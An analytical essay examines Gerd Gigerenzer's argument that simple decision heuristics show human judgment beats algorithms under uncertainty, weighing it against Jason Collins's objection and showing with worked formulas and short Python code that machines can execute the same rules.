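# Do Simple Rules Show That People Can Beat Machines? Decision Heuristics and the Case for Human Judgment

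## What does the argument say, and which step is missing?

A decision heuristic is a simple rule for reaching a judgment from very little information. A shopkeeper uses one when she expects next week's sales to equal last week's, and a fielder uses one when he catches a ball by running so that it seems to move in a straight line at a constant speed. Since the 1990s the German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues have tested rules like these against statistical models with many more inputs, and the simple rules have often predicted as well or better. Gigerenzer concludes from this work that people keep an advantage over artificial intelligence in uncertain, changing situations. He argues this most fully in *How to Stay Smart in a Smart World* (2022), which has the subtitle *Why Human Intelligence Still Beats Algorithms*.

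Strictly, an algorithm is any procedure of definite steps that gives an output for each input, whoever or whatever carries it out. A rule of thumb that someone can write down is therefore an algorithm. This causes confusion in the debate because people ordinarily use the word to mean a large computer model. A machine, likewise, is any automatic system, from a one-line program to a large AI model.

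### Risk, uncertainty and simple rules

The economist Frank Knight separated risk from uncertainty in 1921. *The rationality wars* (Gigerenzer, 2024) defines the two terms using the statistician Leonard Savage's idea of a small world, in which the decision-maker can foresee every possible state of the world and every consequence of each action. Roulette is a small world with known probabilities, so it is a situation of risk. A slot machine with a hidden bias is a small world with unknown probabilities, which Gigerenzer calls ambiguity. Under uncertainty, the list of possible states is incomplete. John Maynard Keynes gave as examples the prospect of a European war and the price of copper twenty years ahead. Nobody can sensibly spread probabilities that add up to one over an incomplete list, so nobody can calculate a best choice.

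The Chicago economist Milton Friedman thought the distinction between risk and uncertainty was invalid and proposed treating people as if they assigned a numerical probability to every conceivable event. This dispute is about whether a best choice exists under uncertainty. It doesn't settle whether people or machines predict better, which we can test by comparing their forecasts with the outcomes.

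A simple rule, or heuristic, ignores part of the information in order to decide faster and with little loss in accuracy, according to the standard definition quoted in *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise*. It consists of a search rule, a stopping rule and a decision rule. Take-the-best, a heuristic from Gigerenzer's group, has all three. To judge which of two schools has the higher drop-out rate, a person using take-the-best looks at the cues (the pieces of information that help to predict drop-out) in order of how well each one predicts, starting with attendance. The person stops at the first cue on which the schools differ, picks the school to which that cue points, and ignores the remaining cues.

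A complex model weighs many cues together and estimates the weights from past data. COMPAS, a commercial program that scores defendants for American courts, takes in more than 130 variables. The more a modeller has to estimate, the more estimation error the model contains, and the less accurate its predictions are when the future differs from the data. Gigerenzer likes to illustrate this with Harry Markowitz, who won a Nobel prize for a method of choosing an optimal mix of investments. The method requires estimates of every asset's average return, its variance and its covariance with every other asset. In Fractal's *Human decision making in the time of growing automation*, an interview about the book, Gigerenzer says that Markowitz split his own retirement money equally across the assets, a rule that needs no estimates.

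Gigerenzer derives the stable-world principle from these distinctions. He writes in *Psychological AI* (2023) that complex algorithms work best in well-defined, stable situations with large amounts of data, whereas human intelligence "has evolved to deal with uncertainty", whether data are plentiful or scarce. Chess and Go are the usual examples of stability. The book's examples of uncertainty, which Performative Bafflement quotes in the hostile review *Human relevance's last gasp*, are hiring an employee, forecasting an election and predicting infection rates. No computer can calculate the perfect move from every chess position, yet computers beat every human player. Under the principle, a situation can be stable even if its best answer cannot be calculated, as long as the rules stay fixed.

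Neither half of that principle compares a person's accuracy with a machine's. The half about algorithms compares how complex algorithms perform in two kinds of situation, and the half about people describes what minds evolved to do. In slides for a 2021 lecture, Gigerenzer gives a version that compares two kinds of model, in which complex models are likely to predict well in stable situations and simple models in uncertain, dynamic ones. The book has "human intelligence" where the slides have "simple models".

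### Gigerenzer's case for human judgment

Gigerenzer is arguing against the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. The book quotes Kahneman's advice in a passage that Rowe (2025) excerpts in *From the Page*: "You should replace humans by algorithms whenever possible." Gigerenzer thinks this advice misjudges the mind. People have what he calls an adaptive toolbox, a set of simple rules that draw on recency, recognition, trust and imitation, and they choose among them to suit the situation. Neth and Gigerenzer (2015), in *Heuristics*, argue that uncertainty calls for robust rules, which keep working tolerably well when conditions change, rather than optimal ones.

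As part of the evidence, *Psychological AI* cites studies of firefighters, military personnel and handball players in which the experts tended to take the first option that came to mind, and more time and deliberation tended to add errors. In *The walls of the foyer were a riot of colors* (2025), an interview with his old university, LMU Munich, Gigerenzer says that intuition is a form of unconscious intelligence and works best with long experience of the field.

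The practical advice follows from this picture. In Behavioral Scientist's *Staying Smart in a Smart World*, an interview about the book, Gigerenzer discusses software that predicts whether a defendant will commit another crime. He says the situation is highly unstable and advises against using such algorithms: "Rather, train the experts and put a lot of knowledge into them." The advice to companies in the Fractal interview is to check whether a problem is stable before buying an AI product and, if it is not, to "solve these problems yourself". In The Wall Street Journal's *A Psychologist Explains How AI and Algorithms Are Changing Our Lives*, published in March 2023, Gigerenzer advised against using complex algorithms for a new virus. He said coping with uncertainty is "more how the human mind works", because the mind finds the one or two important cues and ignores the rest.

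Training can improve experts. Gigerenzer taught about 1,000 gynaecologists in continuing education courses. Before the instruction, about 80% of them could not work out from basic statistics how likely a woman with a positive mammogram was to have breast cancer. After an hour of it, almost all of them could. This is evidence against the view that people can't learn to handle probabilities well, but it does not show that a trained doctor does this calculation better than a program, which would get it right without training.

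The position has changed little since the book. In April, Nahai (2026) published the interview *Intuition, Heuristics & Prediction*, subtitled *The Limits of LLMs in an Unstable World* (LLMs are large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots). In El Podcast's *Why AI Still Loses to Humans*, Gigerenzer says, "AI works well where tomorrow is like yesterday; under uncertainty, it falters." Others have adopted the principle. *Artificial intelligence should genuinely support clinical reasoning and decision making* applies it to medicine, on the grounds that common ways of using AI there assume a world that does not change unexpectedly.

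### The argument in four steps

Put together, the subtitle, the advice and the studies of simple rules yield this argument:

1. Complex models predict badly under uncertainty.
2. Simple rules predict better there.
3. People use simple rules.
4. So people beat machines under uncertainty.

Each premise has some evidence behind it. Gigerenzer's group found data sets on which heuristics predicted at least as accurately as random forests and support vector machines, two standard machine-learning methods. People do use such rules, at least for quick judgments. In one study, amateur tennis players and laypeople predicted the winners of Wimbledon matches. In 90% of the cases where they recognised only one of the two players, they picked that player.

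The conclusion still does not follow. The premises are that simple rules do better than complex models and that people can use simple rules, but machines can use them too. For example, a computer can split a sum equally across a list of assets. To reach the conclusion, a defender has to add either that machines can run only complex models or that people do something with simple rules that a program does not do as well.

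The claim that machines can run only complex models is hard to maintain, given that Gigerenzer's own research programme builds human heuristics into software. That leaves the claim about what people do better, and it has to be stronger than it looks. If a person follows a rule perfectly, the person's forecasts are the same as the program's, and the contest is a tie. If the person follows it with occasional slips, things get worse. Suppose that the slips average out to zero and have nothing to do with the rule's own errors. Measure accuracy by mean squared error, the average of the squared gaps between forecast and outcome. Then

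mean squared error of the person = mean squared error of the rule + variance of the slips.

Using simple rules cannot by itself give people an edge over a machine with the same rules. To gain one, people must depart from the rule in ways that are better than random, by seeing something the rule leaves out or by switching to a different rule at the right moment.

The missing premise is easy to miss in the Fractal interview. Gigerenzer explains how a simple rule predicted flu-related doctor visits better than Google's elaborate system. He says that when the human brain has to predict something volatile, it relies on the most recent information, and he goes on, "We, therefore, used a heuristic". That heuristic was a one-line formula, and nobody in the comparison forecast the flu by judgment.

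### Collins's objection

Jason Collins, who writes on behavioural science, makes the objection most clearly in *Simple Heuristics That Make Algorithms Smart*, an essay in Behavioral Scientist. Collins accepts most of Gigerenzer's findings about simple rules. The objection rests on a second body of research, which compares expert judgment with algorithms on the same cases and began with the psychologist Paul Meehl's book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). William Grove and colleagues gathered 136 such comparisons in medicine and psychiatry. The algorithm did better in 63, the two tied in 65, and the expert did better in 8.

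Collins's key observation is that many of the winning algorithms were very simple. Several of Meehl's only counted the factors for and against a diagnosis. The public debate offers a choice between human judgment and sophisticated machine learning, but Collins points to a "third option", the mechanical application of simple models and heuristics. Collins finds no evidence that people using heuristics outperform the same kind of rule when a program applies it consistently.

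Collins attributes part of the gap to noise, the inconsistency of a person who gives different answers to the same question. Nine radiologists who judged the same case of gastric ulcers on separate occasions contradicted themselves around 20% of the time. Software professionals who estimated the effort for one task twice gave figures that differed by as much as 71%. These large inconsistencies are the slips in the equation above. They also weaken the premise that people use simple rules, and Collins infers that for many decisions people either do not use them or use them erratically. The Wimbledon result need not conflict with that, since picking a tennis player is far simpler than reading an X-ray.

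Most contests between people and algorithms took place in stable environments with at least some data, where nothing happened to throw the algorithm off. Gigerenzer expects simple rules to do best in unstable environments, and Collins asks, without answering, whether "simple heuristics in the minds of humans" might beat a mechanical approach there. A defender of human judgment can therefore reply that Grove's 136 comparisons come mostly from stable environments. This is a serious reason to doubt that the old results carry over to changing conditions, but it is not evidence that people would do better in them.

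### Three contests

The four-step argument runs together three contests, and a win in one of them is weak evidence about the others.

Most of the famous wins for heuristics come from studies that compare a simple rule with a complex model and don't test any people. Researchers run both as programs on the same data and compare their errors. The results can show a hospital or a bank which program to install.

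In a contest between a person and a simple rule, both judge the same cases, as in the research that Meehl began. Gigerenzer's own *Psychological AI* contains an example that fits badly with the advice to train the experts. A rule that used only a defendant's age and number of earlier failures to appear predicted who would miss a court date as well as machine-learning models with 64 inputs, and better than professional judges. The advice concerns a different task, predicting new crimes, but Gigerenzer counts both as situations of uncertainty.

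The book's subtitle is about whether a person can beat the best available machine. That machine may run a simple rule, a complex model or a blend of the two, whichever suits the problem, so the person has to beat all of them. Matching or beating a bad machine is not enough. COMPAS, for instance, predicted no more accurately than low-paid online workers with little or no experience of the task, which reflects poorly on COMPAS but is little evidence of how people would compare with better tools.

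The best available machine has also improved since 2022. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) tested five leading language models and found them capable of handling uncertainty, risk and changed rules. Experimenters design such tasks in advance, so the tasks are closer to Savage's small worlds than to a war or a new product. Driving is closer to the uncertainty Gigerenzer has in mind. In the Fractal interview, he cited the unpredictability of human drivers when he forecast that cars able to drive anywhere without human backup would not arrive, and that driverless cars would work only in restricted areas. Waymo's driverless cars do work in restricted areas, but they share the streets with human drivers. Performative Bafflement cites studies in which they had 85% fewer injury-causing crashes per mile than human-driven vehicles, which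 favours the machine in a setting Gigerenzer chose as an example of uncertainty.

### A narrower claim

Much of Gigerenzer's work supports a more charitable reading, in which the doubts are about complex algorithms and current AI, not all machines. The stable-world principle refers to *complex* algorithms, and the advice to companies concerns "current AI applications". Gigerenzer also belongs to a research group, described in Bielefeld University's *Robust Decisions for Humans and AI* (2026), that develops decision strategies for both people and AI. Gigerenzer would be unlikely to spend years on such work while believing that machines could not cope with uncertainty.

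On this reading, much of the concern is with transparency. Defendants can check a score built from their age and missed court dates, but not one built from 130 undisclosed variables. *Psychological AI* therefore recommends looking for an understandable algorithm of equal accuracy before trying to explain an opaque one. This is a strong argument for simple rules but not for human judgment, since a simple rule is just as easy to inspect when a computer runs it, and a judge's intuition is harder to inspect than the rule.

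In the book, Gigerenzer also criticizes what he calls technological paternalism, in which companies and governments steer people through software, and calls for citizens who "want to keep control of their lives in their own hands". Someone may want to choose a job or a spouse without a program's guidance even if the program would predict their satisfaction better. The case for this kind of personal control doesn't depend on whether people or machines forecast better.

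Collins's objection leaves intact the narrower claim that complex models often disappoint under uncertainty and that people should understand and control the tools they use. The book's subtitle makes a wider claim, as does a summary on MIT Learn (2022), which describes machines as not good at "anything involving uncertainty". The advice to solve uncertain problems oneself depends on at least part of that wider claim. That advice is sound only if the person does better than a simple rule would, or if something other than accuracy matters.

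### Writing, choosing and applying a rule

If both people and machines can use simple rules, a human advantage in accuracy could come from how the rules are written, chosen or applied. Writing a rule means picking the cues, their order and the cut-offs. Choosing a rule means deciding that it fits the situation. Applying a rule means carrying it out, case after case. Collins's evidence about noise concerns applying rules. In the same essay, Collins gives people a large part in writing them, since people are "inextricably entwined" in developing algorithms and often supply the knowledge of which cues matter.

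Gigerenzer's picture of the mind depends most on people choosing the right rule for the situation, which he illustrates with a thought experiment. A dozen children in the area have had accidents falling from trees, and only one has had an accident in the river. Yesterday a neighbour said that a crocodile in the river had eaten her child. The past accidents suggest that the river is safer, but any sensible parent sends the child to the trees, because the report suggests that the river has changed. Now suppose the neighbour says instead that her new Volvo has broken down, while the records show that Volvos are reliable. A sensible buyer sticks with the records. Neither always trusting the latest report nor always trusting the long record works in both cases, and the parent and the buyer do well because they know which case they are in.

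This leaves open whether people have this skill in general. In *Gerd Gigerenzer's Gut Feelings*, Collins (2018) reviews an earlier Gigerenzer book, which claims that people unconsciously know which rule to apply and when. Collins calls this the least satisfactory part of the book because Gigerenzer says little about how the selection works. He accepts that people select rules unconsciously, but asks whether they do it well. The crocodile example shows that people can choose well when the answer is obvious to everyone, but hiring, sentencing and forecasting epidemics seldom offer such an obvious clue.

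## Can a machine carry out the same simple rules?

The parent in the crocodile example judges that the river has changed and then follows the rule of going by the latest report. The judgment is hard to write down, but the rule is simple to state, and a program can carry it out. A program can also carry out most of the rules in Gigerenzer's toolbox, but someone or something must first supply the inputs by seeing the ball, remembering the name or deciding whether a candidate is charismatic. If people keep an advantage in applying rules, it probably lies in supplying those inputs, since the steps themselves are trivial.

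### The rules as procedures

The recency heuristic has a single step, predicting that the next value will equal the latest one. Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022) applied it to flu in *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence*. If 3% of last week's doctor visits were for flu, the forecast for this week is 3%, whatever happened in earlier winters.

Tallying means counting the cues in favour and comparing the count with a cut-off. The American historian Allan Lichtman forecasts presidential elections this way. He scores 13 equally weighted statements as true or false, such as that the economy is not in recession and that no major scandal has touched the administration. If at least eight are true, he predicts that the party in the White House will keep it. Katsikopoulos (2024) recounts in *Human and Artificial Decision Making* that in 2016 Lichtman found only seven true and correctly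 predicted that Donald Trump would win. In 2024 his count favoured Kamala Harris, who lost.

Take-the-best, which decides by the first cue on which two options differ, needs more preparation, because the user has to put the cues in order of validity first. Wang, Luan and Gigerenzer (2022), in *Modeling fast-and-frugal heuristics*, define a cue's validity as

validity = correct inferences / (correct inferences + wrong inferences),

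counting only the pairs in which the two options differ on that cue. Suppose that the records cover 50 pairs of schools with different attendance, and that the school with the worse attendance had the higher drop-out rate in 40 of them. Attendance then has a validity of 0.8. If the schools differ on none of the cues, the user picks at random.

A machine can make the same forecasts as take-the-best by adding up weighted cues. With five yes/no cues, it can use the weights 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16 and calculate a total for each school. Each weight is larger than all the later ones together, so later cues can never outweigh an earlier one, and the school with the higher total is the one take-the-best would pick. Laura Martignon and Ulrich Hoffrage proved this equivalence in 2002. The weighted sum is a poor description of how a person decides, though, because it uses every cue and has no stopping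 rule.

A fast-and-frugal tree sorts cases into two groups. *Active learning with human heuristics* defines it as a tree in which each question appears only once, every question has an exit where the user can decide and stop, and the last question has two. These trees are often limited to three questions. A three-question tree has four exits, while a full tree that follows up every combination of three answers has eight.

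The best-known example comes from a hospital in Michigan. Raab and Gigerenzer (2015), in *The power of simplicity*, describe how doctors there sent about 90% of patients with chest pain to the coronary care unit, partly to protect themselves against lawsuits, although only about 25% had a heart problem that warranted it. The hospital tried giving the doctors a chart of some 50 probabilities and a pocket calculator, but they disliked using a tool that they did not understand. Lee Green and David Mehr of the University of Michigan then wrote a tree, published in 1997, which did better than both the chart and the doctors. It has these steps:

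1. Does the electrocardiogram show a particular anomaly, a change in what cardiologists call the ST segment? If yes, send the patient to coronary care. If no, go on.
2. Is chest pain the chief complaint? If no, send the patient to a regular bed. If yes, go on.
3. Is any other listed factor present, such as an earlier heart attack or the use of nitroglycerin for chest pain? If yes, coronary care. If no, a regular bed.

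Suppose a 61-year-old woman comes in because she is short of breath. She mentions some chest pain when a nurse asks, and she takes nitroglycerin for it. Her electrocardiogram shows no ST change, so the doctor moves to the second question, whether chest pain is her chief complaint. Her chief complaint is breathlessness, so she goes to a regular bed and the doctor never considers the nitroglycerin. Had she complained of the chest pain first, the doctor would have gone on to the third question and, on the same facts, sent her to coronary care.

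The order of the questions matters too. A doctor who required two "yes" answers out of three would send a patient whose only "yes" was for an ST change to a regular bed, while the tree sends that patient straight to coronary care.

In Python, a common programming language, the four rules look like this:

```python
import random

def recency(history):
    return history[-1]

def tallying(cues, cutoff):
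    return sum(cues) >= cutoff

def take_the_best(a, b):      # cues run from most to least valid
    for x, y in zip(a, b):
        if x != y:
            return "A" if x > y else "B"
    return random.choice("AB")

def heart_tree(st_change, chest_pain_first, other_factor):
    if st_change:
        return "coronary care"
    if not chest_pain_first:
        return "regular bed"
    return "coronary care" if other_factor else "regular bed"
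```

Any phone can run these lines.

### From Simon's programs to psychological AI

Researchers who study heuristics make it a condition of their work that a machine can carry out the rules. Wang and colleagues require a heuristic to specify its steps in enough detail for a computer to simulate it. They contrast this with one-word explanations such as "availability", Kahneman and Amos Tversky's term for judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. The term doesn't specify where the search for examples starts or ends. Peter Todd, a psychologist in Gigerenzer's group, set out the programme in four stages in *Simple Inference Heuristics versus Complex Decision Machines* (1999): write the heuristic as a computational model, work out which environments suit it, test it on real data, and find out whether people use it. Todd adds that researchers designing rules for artificial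 agents can skip the fourth stage.

A year later Todd and Gigerenzer (2000), in *Précis of Simple heuristics that make us smart*, presented heuristics as models of both living organisms and artificial systems. Their opening example is another tree for heart patients, designed by the statistician Leo Breiman and colleagues. A patient whose systolic blood pressure falls below 91 is at high risk. Otherwise, a patient under 62.5 years old is at low risk, and an older patient's risk depends on whether the heart is beating abnormally fast. Todd and Gigerenzer write that the tree might describe the thinking of an unaided doctor, or it "could be built into an emergency-room machine".

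This way of thinking goes back to Herbert Simon, who won the Nobel prize in economics and the Turing award in computing. In the 1950s Simon and Allen Newell wrote the Logic Theorist, a program that searched for proofs of theorems by trial and error, using rules of thumb such as choosing a step that reduces the distance to the goal. Gigerenzer and Goldstein, in *Herbert Simon on mind as computer*, quote a letter in which Simon refuses to call the comparison between mind and computer a metaphor. He regarded programs that simulate human thought as psychological theories. He and Newell thought one vocabulary could describe how both minds and computers process information.

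Simon's wife, children and graduate students carried out the first test of the Logic Theorist by hand, each carrying out one part of the program. Gigerenzer tells this story in *Psychological AI*, along with an older one. After the French Revolution, the engineer Gaspard de Prony had to produce new mathematical tables for the decimal system. He put a few famous mathematicians at the top to devise the formulas, seven or eight trained analysts in the middle, and 70 to 80 unskilled workers at the bottom to add and multiply. The workers produced about 200,000 logarithms to 14 or 15 decimal places. The project inspired Charles Babbage to design mechanical computers. Prony had separated writing a procedure from applying it, and machines took over the applying first.

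Robots provided early evidence that machines can do well with simple rules. According to Todd, engineers in the 1980s and early 1990s had grown tired of robots that built a complete model of a room, planned a route and then took an hour to move a few feet. Some gave their robots a few rules instead, such as going forward while the path is clear and backing up and turning slightly when it is blocked. These robots moved faster and coped better with surprises. Todd thinks they vindicated simple rules before most of the evidence from human decisions arrived.

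Gigerenzer now calls the approach psychological AI, meaning the use of psychological principles to design algorithms. He limits it to ill-defined and unstable problems because Simon's hopes for it failed in chess, which is a stable one. Simon studied how chess masters think and predicted in 1958 that a computer would beat the world champion within ten years. It took until 1997, and the winning program, IBM's Deep Blue, relied on raw calculation. Gigerenzer's first example for unstable problems is the recency heuristic, which he and his colleagues programmed and which forecast the flu better than Google's system. His second is an algorithm that predicts whether offenders will commit new crimes. Its design draws on the finding that people recall less precise numbers better.

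Gigerenzer calls these cases an "existence proof" that psychology can help design good algorithms. But if a program that uses a human heuristic forecasts well in an unstable situation, a machine can handle at least some of the uncertainty that was left to human intelligence under the stable-world principle.

In psychological AI, the rules still come from people. According to Gigerenzer, the idea of relying on recent events came from research on the mind, and Google's engineers missed it despite testing 450 million algorithms. The two examples also don't show that a program could tell when recency is the right rule to use. A defender of human judgment can therefore give up the claim that people are better at applying rules and still hold that they are better at writing and choosing them. Gigerenzer's practical advice doesn't make this distinction. In the Fractal interview, he recommends solving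 uncertain problems oneself, immediately before discussing how psychology can make machines smart. A company that followed the second suggestion would have a machine for the same problems he had just advised it to solve itself.

### Catching a ball and guiding a missile

Catching a ball looks like a harder case for machines, since the rule depends on a body in motion. The biologist Richard Dawkins wrote that someone who catches a ball behaves as if he had solved differential equations. Gigerenzer and Brighton reply in *Homo Heuristicus* (2009) that there is no evidence that brains do this, and that experiments show players use simpler methods. The simplest is the gaze heuristic, which works once the ball is high in the air. The player fixes his eyes on the ball, starts running, and adjusts his speed so that the angle of his gaze stays constant.

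This works because the tangent of the gaze angle equals the ball's height divided by its horizontal distance from the player. If he keeps the angle at 45 degrees, the height and distance are always equal, so when the ball is 20 metres up, he is 20 metres from the point below it. As the height falls to zero, so does the distance, and the ball comes down where he is. He doesn't have to estimate the ball's speed, its spin or the wind, as he would to calculate the landing point. Bats, birds and dragonflies also hold a constant angle to their prey, and dogs do the same with a Frisbee.

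Guided missiles use a version of this rule. If the direction from a missile to its target stays the same while the distance shrinks, the two are on course to collide. A guidance system therefore measures how fast that direction is turning and steers to stop it:

sideways acceleration = constant × closing speed × turning rate of the line of sight.

Engineers usually set the constant between three and five. In a 2017 history of the gaze heuristic, Robert Hamlin traces it from predators to the Royal Air Force, which came across it shortly before the Second World War, and then to the Sidewinder, an American heat-seeking missile.

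People use the gaze heuristic by following a moving object with their eyes, an ability that took a very long time to evolve. The Sidewinder missile uses a heat sensor instead, and the rule works just as well because it needs only a measurement of an angle. A robot fielder would struggle more with running than with the rule, but its trouble with running wouldn't show that people have better judgment.

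### A learning rule that AI supposedly cannot match

In 2026 the sociologist Douglas Guilbeault and the linguists Spencer Caplan and Charles Yang published a study in the American science journal PNAS on how people learn social conventions, such as whether to greet the neighbours. It examined when a person stops guessing and commits to a norm. Stanford, where Guilbeault works, announced the study with an article by Aimee Levitt, *The Mysterious Process of Human Learning That Machines Can't Copy* (2026). AIhub, an AI news website, reprinted the article as *The secret to human 'brilliance' that AI just can't match*.

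The finding rests on a formula that Yang had devised to explain how children learn grammar. A child who hears "walked", "played" and "jumped" also hears "went" and "sang", and has to work out whether adding "-ed" is a rule with exceptions or no rule at all. According to the Tolerance Principle, which Yang (2018) summarises in *A User's Guide to the Tolerance Principle*, the child treats a pattern as a rule if

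number of exceptions ≤ N / ln N,

where N is the number of cases the child has met to which the pattern could apply, and ln is the natural logarithm. With 20 cases, ln 20 is about 3.00 and the threshold is 6.68, so the child can tolerate up to 6 exceptions. With 100 cases the limit is 21 and with 1,000 it is 144, so the tolerated share of exceptions falls from about a third to about a seventh. In a large sample of speech to English-speaking children, Yang counted 1,022 verbs in the past tense, of which 127 were irregular. The threshold for 1,022 is about 147, so "-ed" passes.

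Yang derives the threshold from processing speed. He assumes that a speaker checks stored exceptions one by one, most frequent first, before applying the rule. If there are too many exceptions, storing every word is faster than using the rule. In ordinary language a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank, so the word at rank r has probability 1/(r × H), where H is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/N. Reaching that word takes r steps, so each word adds 1/H to the average search time, and searching a full list of N words takes N/H steps on average. Yang compares this with the time needed for a rule plus its exceptions, approximates H as ln N, and arrives at a threshold of N / ln N. Friedman, Harnad and Shi (2026) point out in *Tolerance Principle and Small Language Model Learning* that, under this principle, hearing the same example many times makes no difference, because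 only the number of different examples counts.

Guilbeault and colleagues tested whether the same threshold applies to conventions. In their main experiment, groups of 24, 48 or 96 people had to name a face in a picture. Each round, the software paired players at random and rewarded pairs whose names matched. The players could not talk to each other, yet the groups settled on one name within about 30 rounds. When the researchers planted players who kept pushing another name, the group switched to it once the planted players made up about 25% of the group. In a second game, each player used unreliable signals to predict whether someone else would choose red or blue.

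The threshold model has two stages. A player first picks among the names at random, in proportion to how often each has come up. Once the exceptions to one name fall to the threshold or below, the player sticks with it. If a player remembers 20 encounters and 14 partners gave the same name, the other 6 are exceptions and the player commits to that name. With 7 exceptions, the player keeps picking at random. According to Penn Today, the University of Pennsylvania's news service, this model predicted a player's next choice nearly nine times out of ten. A model in which players copy their latest partner was right about eight times in ten, and one in which they choose the most common name about six in ten.

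The study shows that a short formula predicts what people do in these games, and a program can evaluate that formula. The researchers' own results depend on such a program. They simulated groups of artificial agents and found that agents with the threshold learned conventions more accurately than agents that imitated or optimised. These simulations are a clear case of a machine copying a process of human learning. The code is public, in a repository called *name-game*, and the simulations run in plain Python with no additional libraries. Their central rule needs a single comparison, of the number of exceptions with `n / math.log(n)`.

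Guilbeault may have meant something narrower. Levitt describes the finding as a difference between people and large language models, which learn from vast quantities of text, and a language model may well not commit to conventions at this threshold. But the experiments compared people with four models of human learning, not with language models. There is also some evidence that language models can form conventions. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024) reports that groups of language-model agents playing a naming game arrived at shared names on their own. Critics called part of this trivial, because the rules make an agent that has just matched a partner forget every other name. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) answers that this rule is standard in such experiments and doesn't account for two of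 the results: groups leaned towards certain names even when individual agents had no preference, and small committed minorities could overturn an established name. These experiments show that language models can agree on a convention, but not that they do so in the same way as people.

A better defence of the human side is that the formula's threshold determines when to accept a pattern, but not how a learner thinks of one. Guilbeault says that how people go from not understanding to "getting the gist" is still mysterious. Yang makes a similar point about grammar: nobody can count what follows a rule and what breaks it without knowing the rule's form, and a complete account of the rules that children consider is a long way off. This is hardly a problem in the naming game, where the candidates are just the names that partners have used. But a newcomer to a workplace has to notice that there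 might be a rule about who speaks first in meetings before she can count exceptions to it. Noticing possible rules may be a real human strength, but it is part of writing rules, and this study did not test it.

### A rule that needs ignorance

The recognition heuristic is the most serious difficulty for the view that machines can carry out any simple rule. A person using it who recognises only one of two options infers that this option is the larger, richer or more successful one, and ignores everything else. For example, someone who has heard of Munich but not Herne would infer that Munich is the larger city. The heuristic works because people tend to hear more about large cities and good tennis players than about small cities and bad players. According to Raab and Gigerenzer, it predicted the winners in studies of the Wimbledon men's tournament better on average than the official rankings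 or the experts' seedings. But a person who has heard of every city cannot use the rule, and a computer with a complete database seems to be in the same position.

Daniel Goldstein and Gigerenzer worked out in 2002 how much this ignorance can be worth. Suppose there are N items, of which a person recognises n, and that the person answers questions about randomly chosen pairs. Three kinds of pair can come up. If the person recognises exactly one item, the heuristic gives the right answer with probability α, the recognition validity. If the person recognises both, other knowledge gives the right answer with probability β. If the person recognises neither, a guess is right half the time. The expected share of correct answers is

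2n(N − n) / N(N − 1) × α + n(n − 1) / N(N − 1) × β + (N − n)(N − n − 1) / N(N − 1) × ½.

Let recognition be right 80% of the time and knowledge 60%. For 100 items the formula gives:

| Items recognised | Pairs with exactly one recognised | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 50% |
| 25 | 38% | 62% |
| 50 | 51% | 68% |
| 60 | 48% | 68% |
| 75 | 38% | 67% |
| 100 | 0% | 60% |

Someone who recognises half the items does eight points better than someone who recognises them all. The person who recognises everything can't use recognition, the better cue, and must rely on weaker knowledge in every pair. This "less-is-more" effect appears whenever α is greater than β. The formula keeps α and β fixed while n changes, which is a strong assumption, because a person who learns the names of 50 more cities usually learns something else about them too. The size of the effect in practice is therefore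 uncertain, though its logic is sound.

A machine can get round its lack of ignorance by borrowing someone else's. Give a program the list of the 50 items that this person recognises, and let it apply the same heuristic. It will score the same 68%. It can also do something that the person can't. In pairs where the person recognises neither item, the program does not have to guess, since it has its own knowledge of both. If that knowledge is right 60% of the time in these pairs too, the program's score is

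0.505 × 0.8 + 0.495 × 0.6 = 0.70.

The program uses whether a person would recognise a name as one more cue, so it benefits from that person's ignorance while also using information about all 100 names. A person can have only one of these benefits, because no one can know all 100 names and still be unfamiliar with 50.

For the 2005 Wimbledon tournament, Benjamin Scheibehenne and Arndt Bröder asked amateur players and laypeople which competitors' names they recognised, and ranked the competitors by how many people knew them. Predicting that the better-known player would win each match was right 70% of the time. The ranking depended on what people recognised, but making each forecast only required comparing two numbers, which a machine can do. Betting odds were more accurate.

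Counts of mentions can replace the survey. Goldstein and Gigerenzer found that the Chicago Tribune wrote more often about larger German cities, and that Americans were more likely to recognise the cities it mentioned often. Since the newspaper links a city's size to a reader's memory, a program can count the articles directly. Counts also give more detail than recognition. A reader who has heard of both cities can't use the heuristic to choose between them, but a program can still compare 500 mentions with 40. Counts mislead when publicity stops following quality, as when a company advertises heavily, but people's recognition fails for the same reason.

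Recognition therefore gives people a modest role. A survey can collect useful data on what they have and haven't heard of, but providing that data doesn't make people better at forecasting.

### Do the rules depend on human capacities?

Gigerenzer and Brighton attribute the accuracy of heuristics partly to the "evolved mental abilities" that the rules exploit. Gigerenzer counts recognition, trust, imitation and systematic forgetting among these abilities. This is plausible as an account of where the rules came from, since people without good recognition memory would have had no use for the recognition heuristic. But it would support an advantage over machines only if a machine couldn't get the same inputs in some other way.

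This looked more convincing in 1999, when Todd observed that nobody had built a machine that recognised faces as well as a two-year-old child. Phones now unlock when they recognise their owner's face. People also beat machines for decades at picking out one voice in a noisy room, until, as Katsikopoulos notes, engineers in 2015 built a system that separated three overlapping voices with 97% accuracy. Forgetting is even easier for a machine. A program that follows the recency heuristic, an extreme case of forgetting, keeps one number and discards the rest. Guilbeault and colleagues included imitation among the rules they gave their simulated agents.

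Trust is less straightforward. A patient who follows the rule "take the treatment that my doctor recommends" uses the doctor's advice as the only cue. A program can do the same if it has a list of reliable sources or rates them by their record, as an email filter rates senders. But the patient's trust also affects the doctor, who knows that someone is relying on her and will hold her responsible. A reliability score has no such effect on its own. This is a good reason to value trust between people, but it has more to do with how the doctor behaves than with how well the patient predicts, so it doesn't give the patient an advantage over a program in judging which treatment will work.

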